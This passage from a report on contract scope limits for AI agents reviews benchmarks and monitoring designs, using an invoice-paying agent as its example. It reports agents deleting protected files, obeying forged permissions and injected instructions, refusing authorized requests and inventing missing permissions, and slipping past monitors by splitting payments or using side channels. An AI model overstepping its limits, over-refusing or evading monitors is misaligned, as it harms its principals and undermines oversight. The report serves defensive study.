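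| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not ask before finishing | 21.6% |

More reasoning made no difference overall because its effects on the models cancelled out. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits less often (13.9 percent, down from 17.0), while Claude Sonnet 5 did so more often (19.6 percent, up from 16.2). So a provider can't assume that more reasoning will make its agent keep to its limits.

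The malicious instructions included forged approvals and commands hidden in files. The ordinary pressures included vague requests and approved procedures that took more steps than an available shortcut. Agents gave in to the ordinary pressures more often, perhaps because developers train models to resist planted commands but not inconvenience. If the same holds for the invoice agent, it may be more likely to break the approval rule when a manager takes three days to approve a payment than when a fraudster sends a fake approval, though the fraudster could still do more damage.

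Agents showed little sign of being more careful when the forbidden action was harmful than when it was harmless. The difference in how often they overstepped could easily be due to chance. About 37 percent of all oversteps came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm, and a test for harm alone would have missed them.

The last row is weak evidence that agents should ask more questions, because agents that ask may be more careful anyway, and the tasks that prompt a question may be ones where the limit is easier to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only after its first overstep, too late to get permission for that action. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, because it always replied and never approved anything by mistake.

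While building the tasks, Zhang and colleagues had a model check that nothing the agent could see revealed the boundary. The 19.2 percent therefore mostly measures how well agents work out limits that nobody has stated. A scope declaration in a contract states those limits, so agents might do much better with one.

### Does it help to spell out the scope?

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an action overeager if the user's request doesn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the computer or reads a location the researchers had marked as sensitive, such as a password file. This is narrower than an overstep, because reading harmless files without authorization doesn't count.

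In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file. The settings file holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

For the direct test, the researchers wrote two versions of the request in each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a section stating what the user consented to. They gave both to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models. Without the section, Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent (from none of the scenarios to 13) with the Chinese model GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

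This leads Qu and colleagues to suspect that an agent with a written scope stops working out where the boundaries are and just matches its actions against the wording. If they are right, researchers can't use the test to measure how well agents infer boundaries, though a customer with a written scope declaration may not care why the agent obeys it.

The customer should care about the cases the wording misses, and real instructions leave out far more than this declaration does. Suppose a supplier writes to say that it has a new bank account. An agent that matches wording would leave the existing record alone because it "may not change bank details", but it might add the supplier to the list a second time with the new account number. The declaration rules that out by letting the agent only read the list, but no sentence in it says "do not add suppliers". An agent that understood the purpose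 of the rule would see that the new entry defeats that purpose.

The paired test can't show which kind of agent Claude Code is, because both kinds would do better with the scope section than without it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to write scopes that rule out some tempting actions by name and others only by implication, then compare how often agents took each.

The size of the benefit is also in doubt. Qu and colleagues built a larger set of 500 scenarios, varying how explicitly they stated the scope along with the style of the request, the files and the temptations. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the overeager rate was 14.4 percent when nothing stated the boundary, 12.2 percent when a file hinted at it, and 11.8 percent when the request stated it. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 13.2 to 10.1 percent. These differences of about 3 points are too small to distinguish from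 chance.

With about 168 scenarios at each level, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly 7 points either way. The true benefit in the larger set could be between zero and about 10 points, but is unlikely to be 17. The researchers say they picked the 76 scenarios by hand and that the effect there is probably close to the largest one could expect. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. When the researchers repeated part of it with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the scope section was 6.6 percent instead of 21.1.

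A limit stated in words can fail completely. In one scenario, an agent running GLM-4.6 deleted a whole folder of old files that it was not supposed to touch, even though a note inside was marked "do not delete".

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a scope declaration. They gave ten models a list of the actions the current user was permitted to take at a fictional consulting firm where, for example, only the head of strategy could see personnel files. The test has 135 pairs of requests. In some pairs, the same request comes once from someone with permission and once from someone without it. In others, the request is in a document, and the two versions differ in who wrote the document or what the permissions cover. A model passes a pair only if it acts in one case and refuses in the other, so it can't succeed by always refusing.

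Without any information about permissions, the models refused 40 percent of the unauthorized requests. With the permissions list alone, they refused about 83 percent, and with the list and a label naming each document's author, they refused 86 percent. This is stronger evidence that a written scope helps than the paired test provides, because it covers more models and the same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the test in a fictional hospital.

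But the list did not help the models carry out authorized requests. They failed 37 to 39 percent of those whatever information they had. In a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused in 22 percent because the material was sensitive, with remarks like "this is HR data", even though the user was entitled to it. In another 12 percent it claimed, with no basis in its instructions, that the user lacked some permission. Some of the other failures occurred because the test gave the model too few turns, but without those the models would still have completed only two-thirds of the authorized requests.

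The models also made very different mistakes. With the full information, Grok 4.20 carried out 79 percent of the authorized requests but refused only 32 percent of the unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models refused at least 98 percent of the unauthorized requests but carried out 33 to 61 percent of the authorized ones. A provider that cared only about its scope promise would choose one of these cautious models. The manufacturer's agent might then never pay too much without approval, but also refuse to pay a listed supplier $3,000 because the invoice looks confidential.

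Other people can also forge written permissions. For example, a supplier could add a line to an invoice saying that the finance director had already approved it. When Siu and colleagues hid a false permission or a false author label in a document, the models acted on it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false permissions.

### Do some products keep to their limits better?

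Qu and colleagues ran their 500 scenarios on four coding products, with six models between them, for about 7,500 runs in total. The product seemed to matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands, an open-source product. The researchers attributed the lower rate to the way OpenHands stops to ask whether it should continue.

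Several of the same researchers then ran a larger test and got a very different ranking. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs, with the same four products and five models. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appears in both studies, were as follows:

| Product | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
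| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from by far the best in the earlier study to by far the worst in *SNARE*. Much of the change probably comes from how the researchers counted overeager runs. The earlier study looked for particular forbidden actions, but *SNARE* also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind a new file or removes an existing one, even if the user would have been happy with that, so an agent that saves its notes in the working folder would fail. *SNARE* also chose scenarios differently for each product and let the products use their default settings for secondary models.

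Neither ranking is therefore a good basis for choosing an agent. The same researchers rated the same model in the same product at 1.1 percent and 42.8 percent using different scenarios and counting rules, so a contract's promise that an agent "rarely exceeds its scope" means very little until the parties agree on how to count.

### From test rates to ordinary use

AuthorizationBench and SNARE measure different agents on different tasks with different definitions, so their similar headline rates, 19.2 and 19.51 percent, don't confirm each other. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work, and nobody seems to have a good one.

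Most features of the tests raise the rates. Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong. Qu and colleagues included a scenario in their 500 only if a scripted careless agent would fall into more of its traps than a cautious one. They also turned off the confirmation prompts that normally let a user stop a risky action.

In SNARE, the software learned which scenarios most often elicited overeager behaviour from each agent and then used them more. It also added pressure, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes", and sometimes a phrase like "Feel free to clean up anything else", which an agent could reasonably read as permission to delete an extra file. The researchers say they measured how often they could elicit overeager behaviour, not how often it happens.

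Errors in judging may inflate the rates as well. In their first study, Qu and colleagues judged the runs with fixed rules instead of a model, and had people check 50 of the runs. The rules had flagged 25 of those, and the people agreed with 19 of the flags. The six false alarms all involved the same kind of scenario, so the researchers can probably fix the problem.

Other features lower the rates. Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions on their list, so they would miss an agent that overstepped in another way. They also stopped each run after about five minutes or 35 turns. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small inbox before it failed on a large one, and a five-minute test would probably have missed the problem.

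The models in these studies are also no longer the newest. Siu and colleagues published in November but ran their tests in April and May. Zhang and colleagues used more recent models, but every configuration they tested still overstepped in at least a tenth of its runs. The stronger models released since then may do better, but the mixed results for reasoning effort make that uncertain.

A provider could regularly break its scope promise even if its agent were far more reliable than any of these. If 100 of the manufacturer's invoices exceeded $5,000 each month and the agent skipped the approval for only 1 percent of them, the provider would break the promise about once a month. Testing can't easily rule out rates this low. To be 95 percent confident that the agent skips fewer than one approval in 1,000, the provider would need about 3,000 large test invoices in a row without a skip, since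 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test invoices would also have to resemble the real ones, and the provider would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

The provider can avoid most of this work for the payment limits by enforcing them in code, but it may have to rely on how the agent interprets the written rule on supplier data.

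## Which scope limits can software check?

A monitor can enforce the invoice agent's $5,000 limit because every payment request contains an amount, and that amount is either over $5,000 or not. Many other limits are harder to check. Software can check a limit by itself only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the monitor has the facts the rule mentions, and the rule gives a definite answer in each case.

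The first condition fails if the agent has a way around the monitor. If the invoice agent also has a web browser, it could pay a bill on a supplier's website with a saved card, and a monitor attached to the payment tool would never receive the request. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the first major attempt to work out what monitors can enforce, warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. For example, a bank transfer usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read, so an invoice agent that can't email suppliers could still send them messages in the payment reference.

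A monitor may lack the facts it needs to check a limit because people keep them somewhere else. If a manager approves a payment by phone and nobody records the call, the monitor can't tell that payment from an unapproved one. For other rules, such as a requirement that payments be "reasonable", even complete records can't definitively show whether the agent complied.

These conditions are enough to detect a breach. To prevent one, the monitor must also be able to stop the action, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. Basin (2012) refined the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

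### Rules about one payment and rules about the day

The simplest rules concern a single action. Leaving approvals aside for a moment, every payment p must satisfy

amount(p) ≤ 5,000.

The monitor needs no memory to check this. For the daily limit it has to keep a running total:

amount(p) + total of today's earlier payments ≤ 50,000.

The total must include payments that the bank hasn't processed yet. Otherwise the agent could send twenty payments of $4,000 in a minute while the recorded total stayed at zero.

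The approval rule also depends on history:

If amount(p) > 5,000, then before p someone approved that amount for that supplier, and no earlier payment used the approval.

The last part is easy to leave out. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a formula for a similar rule, that an agent may issue a refund only after a policy check:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

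The symbols mean "not" (¬), "until" (U), "or" (∨) and "always" (G), so the formula requires either that no refund happens until a check has happened, or that no refund ever happens. After one check, the agent could issue fifty refunds without violating the formula. If the manufacturer used the same formula, a single approval in the morning would allow every large payment for the rest of the day.

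Even correct versions of the declared limits leave a gap. Suppose a supplier bills $12,000 for a machine part and the agent pays it in three instalments of $4,000 on the same afternoon. Each payment is below $5,000, and together they are far below $50,000, so the monitor allows all three and nobody approves a $12,000 expense. A rule that adds up payments by invoice would catch this:

amount(p) + total of earlier payments on the same invoice ≤ 5,000, unless someone has approved the invoice.

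The first $4,000 still goes through. The second payment would bring the total to $8,000, so the monitor holds it.

This rule depends on the invoice number attached to each payment. If the agent fills in that number and labels the instalments 881-A, 881-B and 881-C, the monitor will treat them as three invoices. Grouping payments by purchase order is safer, because the manufacturer issues those numbers and the monitor can reject one that doesn't exist. Grouping them by supplier would need no number, but would also hold payments to a supplier that had sent three genuine invoices for $2,000.

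The manufacturer would have to add the new rule to the contract as well as to the software. Item 2 of the declaration allows up to $5,000 "per payment", so an agent that splits an invoice into smaller payments hasn't broken that limit.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing must never happen, where any violation occurs at a definite point and nothing the program does later can repair it.

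The monitor can't enforce a rule that tolerates a temporary violation, because it has access only to the steps taken so far. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor has to halt it as soon as those steps would break the rule if no others followed, even if the next step would have corrected the violation.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, where it blocks only sending.

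Monitoring works less well for a rule that something good must eventually happen. If the invoice agent must pay every valid invoice at some point, no delay definitely breaks the rule, because the agent could still pay later. Halting the agent wouldn't get anyone paid either. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but can't make the seller provide it.

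Adding a deadline to an obligation lets a monitor record a breach but not prevent it. "Pay every valid invoice by its due date" is a safety property because the breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. A provider therefore can't guarantee punctuality in the way it can guarantee a payment limit.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the monitor more power by letting it suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. If the monitor must pass on each valid action before receiving the next, and the program might attempt any action, it can still enforce only safety properties. If it can delay actions without changing their effect, it can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single finished run, by holding actions back until the sequence so far satisfies the rule.

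Their example is a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor lets the sale through only when it has seen both the attempt to take the apples and the payment. The manufacturer could use the same method to enforce a rule that every payment needs a matching entry in the accounts. Whichever the agent does first, the accounts are briefly wrong, so a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop every payment. A monitor that can delay actions would hold the payment until the agent had made the entry.

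Delay works less well when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. A monitor can hold a payment for an hour, but if it holds a search of the supplier list, the agent can't decide what to do next. A monitor also can't insert every missing action. It could add an accounting entry, but adding an approval would be forgery. *Edit Automata* leaves open which rules such monitors can enforce on programs that may never finish. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes the enforceable rules as including every safety property but only some of the rules that require something good to happen.

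### Rules about where information goes

Suppose the manufacturer buys brackets from two competitors, Alder and Birch, and doesn't want Birch's prices to influence what it pays Alder. The agent pays Alder $700 towards a disputed surcharge. The record of that run contains a payment of $700, whether or not Birch's prices had anything to do with it. To find out, someone would have to know what the agent would have paid if Birch's prices had been different. The rule therefore compares runs:

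For any two runs that differ only in Birch's prices, the payments to Alder are the same.

Schneider had already noted that no monitor watching a single run can enforce exactly this kind of rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of rules about sets of runs. Service level agreements are also rules of this type. A target of 99 percent correct payments is an example, since a single wrong payment doesn't breach it.

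*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages for writing these rules and algorithms for checking them, including some that monitor running systems. More simply, the manufacturer could run the agent many times on copies of Alder's invoice, changing only Birch's prices, and compare the average payments. One pair of runs would prove little, because a language model may act differently on identical inputs.

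A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule that it can check by watching a single run, such as forbidding an agent that has opened Birch's file from paying Alder until it starts afresh. This rule has the same form as Schneider's rule about files and messages. It prevents the leak if the monitor covers every way to read Birch's prices, but it also blocks harmless work. For example, an agent might have to open both suppliers' files to work out which of them sent an invoice with no letterhead, and the rule would then stop it from paying Alder.

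### Rules about purpose

Item 5 of the declaration, the rule on supplier data, is easy to write as a formula:

For each use u of supplier data, purpose(u) = paying an invoice.

The formula doesn't help, because no tool call contains a purpose for the software to look up.

The manufacturer can replace part of this rule with one that software can check. For example, the new rule might let the agent open a supplier's record only while it is processing an invoice from that supplier. This would stop the agent from browsing the whole list for overpriced contracts, but it could still note the prices on each invoice it processed and compare them at the end of the month.

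Most of the rest of the declaration is easier:

| Clause | When software can check it | What the check needs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only invoices, purchase orders and the supplier list | Before the action | The monitor has to cover every tool that opens records. |
| 2. Pay only suppliers on the list | Before the action | The monitor can't tell whether an account on the list is genuine. |
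| 2. Pay at most $5,000 at a time | Before the action | The payment request contains the amount. |
| 2. Pay at most $50,000 a day | Before the action | The running total has to include pending payments. |
| 3. Get approval above either limit | Before the action | Whether the approver understood the request is a matter of judgement. |
| 4. Don't change bank details | Before the action | The monitor has to cover every tool that edits supplier records. |
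| 4. Don't write to anyone outside the company | Before the action for a single address, afterwards for a mailing list | Only the delivery log shows whether a list included outsiders. Whether a payment reference is a message is a matter of judgement. |
| 5. Use supplier data only to pay invoices | Afterwards in part, otherwise by judgement | Logs can show that the agent opened a supplier's record without an invoice from that supplier. |

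Paying invoices is a favourable example because it takes few kinds of action, and most of them involve numbers or names on a list. Even here, the monitor compares the agent's actions with the company's records and can't verify that the records are true. If a fraudster gets onto the supplier list, a payment to them passes the check in the second row.

### Proving each action safe in advance

Several researchers have proposed formal contracts, which software can apply directly. The most ambitious proposal, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), requires an agent to supply, with every tool call, a mathematical proof that the call can't break the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

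The contract defines a set of states, which record facts such as the amount spent so far, and a constraint that every state must satisfy. Each tool has a model of the states it could produce. Before a call, the agent must prove that from every permitted state consistent with what it can see, every state the tool might produce will satisfy the constraint. It must also prove that the tool's model covers the call, so that a call the model doesn't describe can't pass by default.

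For the invoice agent's daily limit, the state would include the day's total and the constraint would be total ≤ 50,000. Suppose the payment tool's model allows the total to rise by the amount paid plus a fee of up to $25. If the agent sees a total of $45,200 and wants to pay $4,500, the worst case is

45,200 + 4,500 + 25 = 49,725,

and the proof is easy. But if the agent can't see up to $500 of pending payments, the worst case is $50,225 and no valid proof exists. The Airlock refuses the payment, even though the true total might have stayed within the limit.

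Because the Airlock only checks proofs, it can enforce constraints that no program could decide on its own. The parties still have to state those constraints precisely. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even if the action is safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof rests on four assumptions: the checker accepts only valid proofs, the tools do only what their models describe, the contract starts in a permitted state and keeps itself in permitted states, and the Airlock runs as designed. To protect real money, the recorded state must also match reality, and the constraint must express what the parties want. In their example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match, so the agent could prove that it had met every clause even if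 the trip was unusable.

They have checked their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but they report no tests with actual agents. They leave open how often agents would find proofs in time, what the system would cost, and whether people would write the contracts they intended.

Their list of assumptions is also useful in an ordinary contract, without the Airlock. For each assumption, the parties record whether they have proved it, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk by testing, or accepted the risk. In the invoice contract, the bank might be responsible for the maximum fee and the manufacturer for the supplier list.

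### Deciding whose breach it was

Xiao and colleagues built a monitor, ContrAgent, that divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For the invoice agent, the assumption might be that the accounting system returns a supplier record updated within the last day, and the guarantee might be that the agent pays the account in that record. If the record is a month old, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment, here the manufacturer's system. If the record is fresh but the agent pays another account, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the agent.

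This could help with the exceptions for faulty customer data that providers are likely to demand, but the software can test only whether a record is recent, not whether it is correct. Also, under ContrAgent's definitions, a failed assumption excuses the agent for the whole run, even if the assumption failed after the breach. Someone judging from logs could therefore blame the manufacturer for a bad payment the agent made at 10 a.m. because the manufacturer's accounting system returned an old record at 3 p.m. A live monitor would have blocked the payment, and starting a new run for each invoice would mostly avoid the problem.

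Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the user wants. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the results were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
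| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of the model, written instructions blocked 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. On tasks with ten or more constraints, an agent that had the procedure in its instructions completed 18 percent of what it was allowed to do. These results support enforcing checkable rules in code, as the last section suggested for payment limits.

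ContrAgent did less well when the researchers applied the same rules to 5,435 recorded runs in which various agents had broken a procedure. It detected about 75 percent of them. It rarely misread the facts, and Xiao and colleagues attributed the misses to gaps in the rules.

The other tests were replays or reviews of recorded runs. In one, attackers had hidden instructions in emails and documents that the agent read. ContrAgent would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent across 22 models, while wrongly blocking 0.8 percent of ordinary tasks. It had the advantage of being given the legitimate recipients for each task. The manufacturer could supply similar information from its supplier list, but the owner of a general-purpose assistant usually has no such list.

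Another test shows how strict rules can produce trivial breaches. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, completed 25 to 60 percent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it never completed a task in all four without breaking a rule. The main cause was a ban on sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in nearly every successful run. Without that rule, it completed 59, 26 and 19 percent of tasks in the three fields in all four attempts with no violation. A contract that gave the customer a $500 credit for every violation would penalize this breach as heavily as an unapproved refund.

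ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report every event accurately and on people to review the rules, which a language model helped to write. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so they have an interest in the results.

### Limits on resources and quality

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) puts scope and results in one formal contract. Its seven parts are the inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. A contract for a code-review agent might allow 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and require the agent to identify 80 percent of the problems correctly.

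In one reported incident, two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. A spending limit would have stopped them, and software can enforce one without judging whether the conversation was useful.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens when limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and 34,606 with no token limit and up to six rounds. The success rate was 52.9 percent with limits and 60.0 percent without. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality. The limited agents also received running reports of their budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of enforcing the limits from the effect of the reports.

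In a second experiment, on 50 research topics, a coordinating agent divided a budget among three other agents and never handed out more than it had. The software checks this when the budget is allocated, so the result was close to guaranteed. But one of the agents, with a budget of 40,000 tokens, had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

An agent can exceed its token limit because the monitoring software gets a model's token count only when the model finishes responding. The software can block the next call, but not the one that breaks the limit. A provider that promises a hard ceiling on spending should therefore stop the agent while the remaining budget still covers the most expensive single call.

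The quality threshold is a different kind of term. Tests can sometimes settle whether code works, but Ye and Tan used language models to grade the research reports. If a contract pays for reports that score at least 80, payment depends on the grader as well as the agent.

### When a language model is the judge

Rules about purpose or quality need interpretation, which a language model can do more cheaply than a person. Software that checks an amount against a $5,000 limit is wrong only if it has a bug, but a language model will sometimes misjudge whether a rule was followed. The manufacturer needs to know how often this happens before it relies on the model's verdicts.

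Suppose the agent processes 2,000 invoices a month and misuses supplier data on 10 of them. A judging model catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 3 percent of proper uses. It will flag 9 real cases and about 60 false ones, so only about 13 percent of its flags will be correct. If the provider owed $500 for each flag, it would pay about $34,500, with only $4,500 for real breaches.

The parties can correct the total for these errors even though they can't tell which flags are wrong. The model flags 69 of 2,000 invoices, or 3.45 percent. The estimated share of real misuse is

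(3.45% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) ≈ 0.52%,

or about 10 invoices, which is right. But the estimate is fragile. If the model's true rate of false alarms were 3.4 percent, the same 69 flags would point to about one case of misuse.

Measuring an error rate that precisely requires checking many decisions. In AuthorizationBench, a person disagreed with the judging model on 3 of 100 decisions, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. For something as rare as misuse of supplier data, the manufacturer would do better to have a person review every flag. At five minutes each, 69 flags would take less than six hours a month. The reviewer should also check some unflagged invoices, because the model misses one real case in ten.

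The judge's false alarms do more harm when it can block actions. On SOPBench, the second model stopped as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but the agent then completed only about a quarter of the permitted ones. A manufacturer that gave such a model control over payments might have very little misuse but leave many suppliers unpaid.

People can also try to influence the judge. Ciliberto and colleagues let parties appoint a model as an "expert" on questions such as whether a hotel suits a family, and point out that a hotel could write its description to get a favorable answer from the expert. The invoice agent's own notes pose a similar risk. If the agent writes "checking Birch's record to confirm an account number", the judge may accept that explanation even though the agent then copied Birch's prices.

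### What to do about disputed verdicts

Ciliberto and colleagues deal with disputes by making the expert's verdict final. The parties fix the model and its instructions when they sign. The system records each answer and returns the same one if asked again about the same evidence, so neither side can repeat the question until it likes the result. The verdict can still be wrong, and the manufacturer would give up its right to challenge an obvious mistake. That may be acceptable for a $500 credit but not for a decision to end the contract.

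The parties also have to decide what happens when there isn't enough evidence. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a third verdict, "indeterminate", alongside pass and fail. For safety rules, it counts as a failure. For quality rules, the parties leave it out of the score and report it separately. Song also distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that didn't work. If the approval system is down, for example, the monitor can't check whether anyone approved a payment. It should hold the payment, but nobody should record a breach. Song illustrates these ideas with constructed examples and doesn't test them against other methods.

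For the limits that software can check, the contract can let the log decide, and any dispute will be about whether the log is accurate. For item 5, the parties might write:

> The Judge is the model, version and instructions in Schedule C. It receives the Agent's tool calls and their results, but not the Agent's explanations. If the Judge flags the Agent for using supplier data for anything except paying invoices, a Reviewer whom both parties have named will examine the flag within five working days. Only the Reviewer can decide that there was a breach, but the Customer may suspend the Agent's access to supplier data in the meantime. If the Reviewer can't decide because records are missing, the Reviewer will rule against the party responsible for keeping them. Either party may ask the Reviewer to examine up to 50 invoices a month that the Judge did not flag.

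Withholding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the judge, but it also removes evidence that might clear the agent. The reviewer can ask for the explanations.

The clause needs a plan for replacing the judge model, because companies retire old models, often on their own schedule. A replacement may flag twice as many invoices even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Before switching, the parties could run both models on a few hundred invoices that the reviewer has already decided, and adopt the new one only if it makes no more mistakes than the old one.

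## How are scope limits enforced in working systems?

Before the invoice agent can move money, its request passes through several pieces of software, and the manufacturer can set limits in each. Suppose the agent has read the $7,200 invoice for parts and is about to pay it without asking anyone. It needs a payment tool, and the tool needs a credential that the payment service accepts. A monitor compares the request with the rules and may hold it for a person to approve. The payment service then runs its own checks, and a log records the outcome.

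### The tools and the credential

The invoice agent can act only through the tools a developer has given it. If the provider never connects a tool for editing bank details, the agent can't edit them, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so or a manager asks it to.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent's software to list a server's tools and call them. A provider can put a program called a proxy between the agent's software and the server. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy that receives the list of tools and every later call, and forwards, holds or blocks each call according to the user's rules.

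Giving an agent only a few tools does little to limit it if one of them is very general. IMDA points out that an agent with a computer and a browser can take any action a person could take with them.

The payment tool identifies itself to the payment service with an access token, which is a string of characters. Anyone who holds the token can usually do whatever it allows, because the service checks the token but not the reason for the request. The invoice agent's token might permit only payments of up to $5,000 to listed suppliers and expire after ten minutes. The payment service would then reject the $7,200 payment even if the monitor had failed.

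Short-lived permissions also stop an agent from keeping access it needed only briefly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that grants permissions for one subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. An invoice agent that opened Birch's file to identify an invoice would lose access to that file before starting on Alder's.

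### The rule that decides each call

The monitor needs rules in a form that software can apply. The manufacturer might write:

> **Allow** a payment if the supplier is listed, the amount is at most $5,000 and the day's total stays within $50,000.
>
> **Ask** about a payment if the supplier is listed.
>
> **Never** change bank details.

A $4,000 payment matches both of the payment rules. In Yan's proxy the strictest matching rule applies, so the monitor would request approval for every payment, and the manufacturer's staff would receive 2,000 requests a month. If the earliest matching rule applied instead, the $4,000 payment would go through and only the $7,200 payment would wait. A contract that includes such a policy should therefore specify how the software resolves conflicts between rules and what it does when no rule matches. When none matches, Yan's proxy refers the action to a person,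 but a cautious manufacturer might prefer to block it.

Some research systems write their rules in a logical language. FORGE, another system in Rashidi's survey, uses Datalog, in which the payment limit might look like this:

permitted(P) :- payee(P, S), listed(S), amount(P, A), A <= 5000.

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so payment P is permitted if its payee S is on the list and its amount A is at most $5,000. A separate program enforces the rule.

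Commercial products already include simpler versions. According to Yan, Anthropic's Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file locations and websites, and a company can manage these rules centrally. OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings with fixed policies and operating system restrictions.

Checking calls before they run can be very effective. Rashidi reports that a system called the Open Agent Passport cut attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero under a strict policy. A strict policy could do that by blocking nearly everything, so the figure means little without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent could still complete. ContrAgent's results on customer-service tasks are more reassuring, since the agent completed almost as many permitted tasks with the monitor as with no rules.

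Someone still has to decide which rules apply to which tools. Yan's proxy uses a language model to sort tools by the kind of consequence they have, such as spending or deleting, based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation where users had banned one kind of action, the proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that performed it and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the other tools. Referring doubtful cases to a person reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by labelling its agent's few tools by hand, but a company with hundreds of tools would find that harder.

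The rules may also be wrong. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement systems in the survey address mistakes made in writing the policy. If a clerk types a limit of $50,000 instead of $5,000, the monitor will enforce the $50,000 limit.

### Isolated environments

Rules about named tools are less useful for an agent that writes and runs its own commands, because one command can do almost anything the computer permits. Developers confine such an agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files its programs can open and which network addresses they can reach. A sandbox for the invoice agent might contain the day's invoices and allow connections only to the accounting system and the payment service.

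Isolation slows agents down, though the slowdown may be modest. According to Rashidi, IsolateGPT keeps an agent's third-party components apart and lets them communicate only through defined channels, which added less than 30 percent overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. For agents that use a browser, ceLLMate controls the requests sent to websites instead of the agent's clicks. Any change to a website has to reach the server as a request, so the rule doesn't need to cover every button.

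Other sandboxes let people undo what an agent has done. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous copy, so it can restore an earlier state in a few milliseconds. Another design groups actions into units that either take effect completely or not at all, and in its developers' own tests it reversed every unit it had to. These methods work well for files but not for payments, because restoring the agent's computer to an earlier state doesn't retrieve $7,200 already paid to a supplier.

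Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access rules on the same tasks, so it is hard to tell which of these protections a company should buy first.

### Approvals, the payment service and the log

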